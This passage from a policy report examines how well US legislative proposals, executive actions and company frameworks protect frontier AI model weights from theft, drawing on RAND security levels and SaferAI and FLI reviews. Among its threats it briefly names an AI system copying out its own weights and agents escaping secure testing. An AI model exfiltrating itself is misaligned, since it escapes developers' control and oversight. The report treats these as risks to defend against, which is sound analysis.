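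So far, the explicit security levels have come from researchers. RAND specifies them in its options, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* does so in its proposal for protecting the riskiest internal models. Legislators could adopt SL4 as a goal and let CISA or CAISI update the measures as attacks change.

### Federal proposals after the summer of 2026

By September, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). California's vetoed SB 1047 also set a reasonableness standard, but it explicitly included sophisticated attackers.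 If the Senate leaves that out, a court might have to decide whether reasonable steps include defending against spies.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an outline of a governance framework for frontier AI on October 7. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* says NIST would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify compliance before release. The summary lists agents that escape from secure testing among the risks, but not theft by a state. An audit just before release would also come too late to stop a spy from copying a model during development.

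A bill reported later that month would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop the release or use of a dangerous model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays reports by Reuters and Politico. This power would be of little use after a foreign government stole a model, because an American court can't stop that government from running its copy.

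Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and AI policy was a major issue for many voters. But concern about espionage that month was mostly about chips. After reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, members of both parties pushed for tighter export controls in the annual defense bill. Such controls could make it harder for a foreign government to run a stolen model at scale, but they wouldn't make the model harder to steal.

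### The executive actions of June 2026

President Trump's early June order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", relies on a voluntary process, so it doesn't create a general duty to defend against state attackers.

The same month, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, barring foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from accessing two of the company's models. The directive in effect restricted access based on nationality rather than on what an attacker could do.

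American export law already has a similar rule: showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Foreign staff may pose some risk, because a government may be able to threaten their relatives at home. But the directive treats a researcher from an allied country like one from a rival, and does nothing about an American engineer who sells the weights. Excluding foreign staff also doesn't stop an intelligence service from breaking in from outside with a chain of zero-days.

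The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which together amounted to "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". ARI wants clear rules instead, so that the consequences for a company don't depend on politics.

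### Whether any proposal requires adequate security

ARI also claims that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI. This claim is about safety practices in general, but it can be tested for security in particular.

The claim is largely right about American law, because the three state laws don't require a developer's security plan to be good enough, and the 2025 defense law covers only AI the Pentagon acquires. The claim would be wrong about Europe, where Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity.

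ARI overstates its case about the proposals. RAND's SAFE-AI would require developers to meet government standards, and inspectors would check the results. S. 5616 would also have made government standards binding, though it had expired by the time ARI wrote. Even Anthropic's framework calls for a "robust" security program, which is close to requiring adequate security, though enforcement is weak.

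ARI's six minimum conditions for a federal law include mandatory standards set by the government, independent checks and a fair procedure for restricting dangerous models, but they don't mention the theft of weights or any kind of attacker. Congress could therefore satisfy all six with a law that didn't require companies to defend against foreign intelligence services. ARI promised a more detailed proposal, which could address this.

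### Objections to a federal duty

RAND rates SAFE-AI as the most burdensome of its options but doesn't estimate the cost. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their most valuable asset, so the cost may seem unnecessary, but that reason doesn't account for the harm an attack could do to other people. That harm justifies a duty, but the duty should vary by model, with protection against states required only for models that a state could use to do serious harm.

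The objection about small firms is partly right about SAFE-AI as RAND wrote it. The baseline controls apply to all three tiers, and a footnote suggests that they could resemble SL3. Taken literally, the proposal would require even a tiny laboratory training a modest model to implement them. Congress could easily fix this by exempting the bottom tier. Anthropic's thresholds would also spare most small firms, because they cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Khan raises the harder problem that a growing company would face many of the costs at once as it reached the frontier, though phasing in the duties would help.

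Stricter security could also slow American research while Chinese developers face no similar rules. A binding law would address Anthropic's worry about losing ground to careless American rivals, but it wouldn't remove the competition from China. Slower progress may still be worth accepting if China could otherwise copy the results. If developers can't yet stop the most capable states, phasing in the requirement would be more sensible than banning training immediately.

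Critics of prescriptive rules worry that officials will fall behind the technology. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* prefers the usually voluntary standards from NIST, which writes them with industry and revises them regularly. Mitch and colleagues share some of this concern and warn that companies may treat government rules as a checklist. Standards based on results reduce this problem, especially if someone tests the defenses. But a voluntary standard doesn't create a duty, and a developer in a hurry could ignore its most expensive parts.

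The most serious objection to a federal duty is that it could give the government too much control over AI developers. Inspectors and NSA testers would learn how to break into the companies that build the most powerful AI, and the NSA is also a spy agency. A future administration might use that knowledge to take a model, or use the power to halt training against a company it disliked. Anthropic suggests several limits on a regulator, such as making it go to court, allowing it to act only on listed violations, and requiring it to treat similar models alike. Those limits would work better for decisions about releasing models than for secret penetration tests. Congress could reduce the danger by assigning the tests to CISA, which has no espionage mission, and by having the company watch and record them.

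The federal government can intervene even without a federal statute. In June 2026, the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models when no law set a security standard the company could meet. A well-written law could limit officials' powers as well as impose duties on developers.

### Coverage of the five test attackers

The proposals address Attacker E, the AI system that copies itself out, more in their rules on loss of control than in their security clauses. OpenAI wants assessors to review how companies monitor AI internally, and Anthropic would require tests for loss of control, but neither proposes a specific barrier to stop a model from copying out its own weights.

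| Test attacker | RAND's SAFE-AI | S. 5616 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ransomware gang | Covered by baseline controls | Left to CISA, though any serious standard would cover it | Covered in general terms | Covered as an external threat |
| B. Engineer who sells the weights | Covered if the baseline matches SL3 | Left to CISA | Covered as an insider threat | Covered as an insider threat, with penetration tests |
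| C. State service running mass phishing | Covered by baseline controls | Left to CISA | Not excluded; ordinary cybersecurity applies | Covered as an external threat |
| D. State service targeting the company | Top tier should stop most standard operations, at about SL4 | Left to CISA | Neither named nor excluded, except as a recruited insider; no stated level | Mentioned in the explanation; coverage depends on the meaning of "robust" |
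| E. The developer's own AI system | Not named | Not named | Loss-of-control tests and reviews of internal monitoring | Loss-of-control tests; no measure specific to weights |

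## What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have mostly studied what AI developers promise rather than whether they keep those promises, because companies publish their safety frameworks but keep most details of their defenses secret. Reviewers therefore know a fair amount about how clearly companies describe their security goals, but much less about which attackers could steal a model today.

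### Scores for the written promises

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with the relevant quotations and their reasoning. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

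Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 51 percent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what other companies already do.

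The overall score is a poor guide to security because it also covers other topics. Stelling and colleagues scored the clarity of each company's security goals separately from the detail of its security measures, and some companies scored well on one and poorly on the other.

For its security goals, G42 scored 90 percent because it promises to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored groups. Google DeepMind got 75 percent for citing RAND's security levels, and Meta got the same for specifying who could access its most dangerous models. OpenAI got 10 percent because it doesn't state how much security is enough.

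Amazon scored highest on measures, at 74 percent, because it wrote nearly three pages on its encryption and other controls. Microsoft scored 49 percent, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 percent each, Meta 10 percent, and xAI and Naver zero.

Amazon came first because it described its defenses, though it didn't specify how strong an attacker they should stop. It names the encryption standard it uses but doesn't say whether it expects to keep out an intelligence service. G42 has the opposite problem. Its goal is very ambitious, but that may just be the result of loose drafting. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

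These scores don't show whether the promised coverage is enough, because Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment exists. A company that clearly promised to stop only amateur hackers could in principle score well for its goal.

Two other criteria come closer to measuring whether security is adequate. The first is whether a company explains why its safeguards are sufficient for the danger its models pose. Google scored highest, at 50 percent, because it gives reasons for each security level, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. The second is whether a company monitors outside changes, such as attackers becoming more capable. Nine companies also scored 10 percent or less on this. That is a serious omission, because security that stopped most criminals in 2024 may not stop criminals with 2026 AI models.

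Some of the scores are out of date because they cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025 and xAI's framework from August 2025, and both companies have since made large changes to these documents. Meta has also dropped the wording on access that earned it 75 percent. Small differences between scores, such as Anthropic's one-point overall lead, mean little because the researchers give OpenAI's governance score as 35 percent in one place and 39 percent in another.

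### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a much wider range of company behavior, including whistleblowing policies and military work. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

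The main comment on security is praise for Google DeepMind's "sound RAND-based security-level mapping", which also earned Google a high score from SaferAI. Both reviews favor a policy that lets readers look up which attackers a company has in mind. But Google only recommends those levels to the industry, and neither review shows that Google meets them.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models became more dangerous. This affects security because a pause is the strongest consequence a company can attach to its own security standard. If a company can keep training a model it can't protect, the standard is closer to a target than a requirement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was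 eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

None of these grades measures how hard a company's weights are to steal. The institute writes that it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create, but a company can test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still have poor defenses.

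### Whether developers have reached SL3

RAND's 2024 report included only a preliminary list of measures for each security level. On August 25, 2026, RAND published a more detailed set for SL3, the level meant to stop organized criminals and insiders. Its 262 controls are adapted from the federal catalog NIST SP 800-53 and address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues had identified 38 methods, some of which only states could realistically use. RAND designed the new controls so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

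By then, Anthropic had been promising protection against non-state attackers for almost three years. During that time, outsiders had no detailed public SL3 checklist for checking a company's defenses.

The defenses may still have been strong, since a company can design good controls without RAND's help. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls in 2025. That number isn't comparable with RAND's 262, because a company might count several of RAND's controls as one.

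The timetable is somewhat better evidence of a gap. A company that already had nearly all the controls would mainly need to document them, which shouldn't take six to 12 months. But RAND may have chosen that period with less prepared companies in mind. In its 2026 report on protecting research ideas, RAND wrote that the measures for lower security levels resemble good practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". That is a cautious guess about protecting ideas, so it doesn't show whether developers have reached SL3 for weights.

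A company that started from scratch when RAND published the controls would finish implementing them between late February and late August 2027. By then, Anthropic's models may already need roughly SL4 security under its own recommendations, so some developers might reach SL3 only after they needed stronger protection.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a firmer claim about where developers are now, putting their security at roughly SL3, but it gives little evidence. It quotes RAND's definitions and mentions two measures at Anthropic that go beyond SL3. One blocks any program that isn't on an approved list. The other limits how fast data can leave, although Anthropic enforces the limit through its network and SL4 requires hardware. The commentary adds that OpenAI may be taking similar steps. It doesn't report any test of a company's defenses or any count of its controls, and it apparently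 predates RAND's new set of controls.

A company can have a few SL4 measures without having reached SL3, because an intruder will look for the weakest point. For example, it could have excellent limits on outgoing data but still give too many engineers access to the weights.

The estimate may also be too generous. SL3 should stop insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not require defending against the employees best placed to take the weights. The commentary itself cites recent mistakes at Anthropic as evidence of "a low baseline security posture", which is hard to reconcile with SL3.

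Some companies may have better defenses than they disclose. Google and Amazon have protected valuable systems for far longer than xAI has existed, so a single estimate for the whole industry probably misses large differences between companies. SL3 is a reasonable guess for the leading companies, but nobody has publicly measured their security.

### Stronger protection for internal models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a better case that SL3, which isn't meant to stop targeted state operations, wouldn't be enough even if every developer had reached it. Recent models would be very useful to an intelligence service. The commentary reports that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

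The commentary therefore proposes that internal models riskier than a company's best public model should have protection that would withstand at least OC4 attackers. The models it has in mind include:

- versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing;
- models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the behavior;
- models with extra training in subjects such as biology, which show how dangerous a stolen or published model could become;
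- models that help with the company's own AI research or monitor its other models.

A company might never test some of these models for dangerous abilities, because it doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI's Critical standard could miss such a model, since it applies only when OpenAI knows or forecasts that a model will cross the threshold. The commentary's solution is for companies to keep an inventory of internal models and automatically screen each one. Staff would then fully assess each risky model, considering what it can do, which systems it can access, and what a thief could do with it.

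This proposal would help less with some models than with others. Suppose a company has a public model protected at SL3 and an internal version of it, without safeguards, protected at SL4. A competent thief can steal the public model's weights and retrain it to stop refusing requests, so the stronger protection for the internal version gains the company very little. It gains much more for a model that is more capable than anything the company sells, because the thief can't get the same abilities from a less protected copy.

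### Two breaches that stopped short of the weights

Past breaches are another way to judge developers' security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the same day that Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations limited access to the model.

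Neither account mentions stolen weights, so neither incident shows that a company broke a promise to protect them. The OpenAI breach better supports the view that such promises are too narrow, because employees discuss research ideas in messages and most of the policies and laws on theft cover only weights.

The Mythos incident is more worrying for a company that relies on restricting access to its most dangerous models. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected organizations, and the restriction failed on the first day. The group apparently got in through an ordinary weakness in how a contractor handled access, the kind of problem that protection against criminals should address.

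Anthropic also made two mistakes in March that exposed information without an attack. A misconfigured system for managing its website revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company intended, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. These mistakes are fairly weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its model weights, which any sensible company guards more closely than its website, but they suggest that its routine checks sometimes fail. SL3 requires two independent layers of security partly so that one such failure doesn't let a thief take the weights.

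Known breaches are also a biased sample. The public is more likely to hear about a careless hacker than about an intelligence service, which has strong reasons to keep a successful theft secret. So it is only slightly reassuring that nobody has reported a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. Suppose someone initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state has already stolen such a model, and thinks the public would hear about only one such theft in ten. After hearing of none, they should lower their estimate only to about 28 percent.

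### Whether open-weight models make theft less important

Some people think this gap in security matters less than it seems, because anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in August 2026 that Chinese labs dominated open models and could reach the frontier within a year. If a model as capable as today's best will soon be free, a thief gains only a head start, and preventing that may not be worth slowing research for years.

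This argument is strongest for dangers that come from large numbers of ordinary users. Once an open model can help a novice make a biological weapon, protecting an older closed model with the same ability achieves almost nothing. The European Code of Practice already has an exemption for such cases.

But a few months can matter a great deal, for instance if a spy can use a stolen model to find software flaws before defenders get access to the model. A head start also matters more if AI starts to speed up research. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate.

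The comparison also usually involves models that the public can use. Developers keep some of their most capable models for internal work, so the gap between an open model and the best model a thief could steal is probably larger than it appears in public rankings. An open model may also match a closed one on general tests but be worse at the particular skill that makes the closed one dangerous.

The gap between open and closed models also depends partly on security. If a foreign developer could copy an American company's weights and research ideas, it could catch up faster and publish the result. Weak security would then help narrow the gap, and people use a narrow gap to argue that security doesn't matter much. It isn't publicly known how often this happens, if at all.

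The argument also depends on developers continuing to publish their best weights. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, and other companies could do the same if their models become more dangerous or more profitable. A company that had neglected its security because it expected open models to catch up might then have to improve it quickly.

Finally, open models do nothing to reduce the danger that someone will sabotage a closed one.

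The argument is a good reason to let security duties lapse once open models overtake a closed one, but a weak one for leaving a company's most advanced model poorly protected during the months when no other model matches it.

### What outsiders can't check

| Question | Public evidence | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers does the company plan to stop? | Lists, RAND levels or general wording in its framework | The detailed threat model behind the framework |
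| Has it installed the controls it promised? | Mostly its own descriptions | Inspections, access records and system settings |
| Would the controls stop a particular kind of attacker? | Almost none | Break-in tests by a team with similar skills, time and money |
| Has somebody already copied the weights? | Incidents that companies or journalists have reported | The company's own records and government intelligence, which may also miss a theft |

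Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company with strong defenses and a brief policy, or overrate one that writes a detailed policy and ignores it. Outsiders can't tell these companies apart without an independent audit. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned any outside process for verifying that their security measures were sufficient, and each scored 25 percent for it.

Even a well-informed outsider may be unable to find out basic facts, such as how many of a cloud provider's employees can access the machines that run Anthropic's models. The redactions in Anthropic's Risk Reports leave similar gaps in what outsiders can learn.

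Readers would learn much more from the result of an independent test than from further description of encryption, and companies could publish that result without revealing details that would help an attacker. For example, an outside team with the resources of an OC3 attacker could state how long it worked and whether it reached the weights.

Testing defenses against states this way would be harder, because few testing companies could match the effort of an OC4 operation. Some of the methods, such as threatening an employee's relatives, would also be illegal to try. Testers could skip part of the work by starting with inside information or a stolen password, but they would then have to judge how likely a real intelligence service was to get that far.
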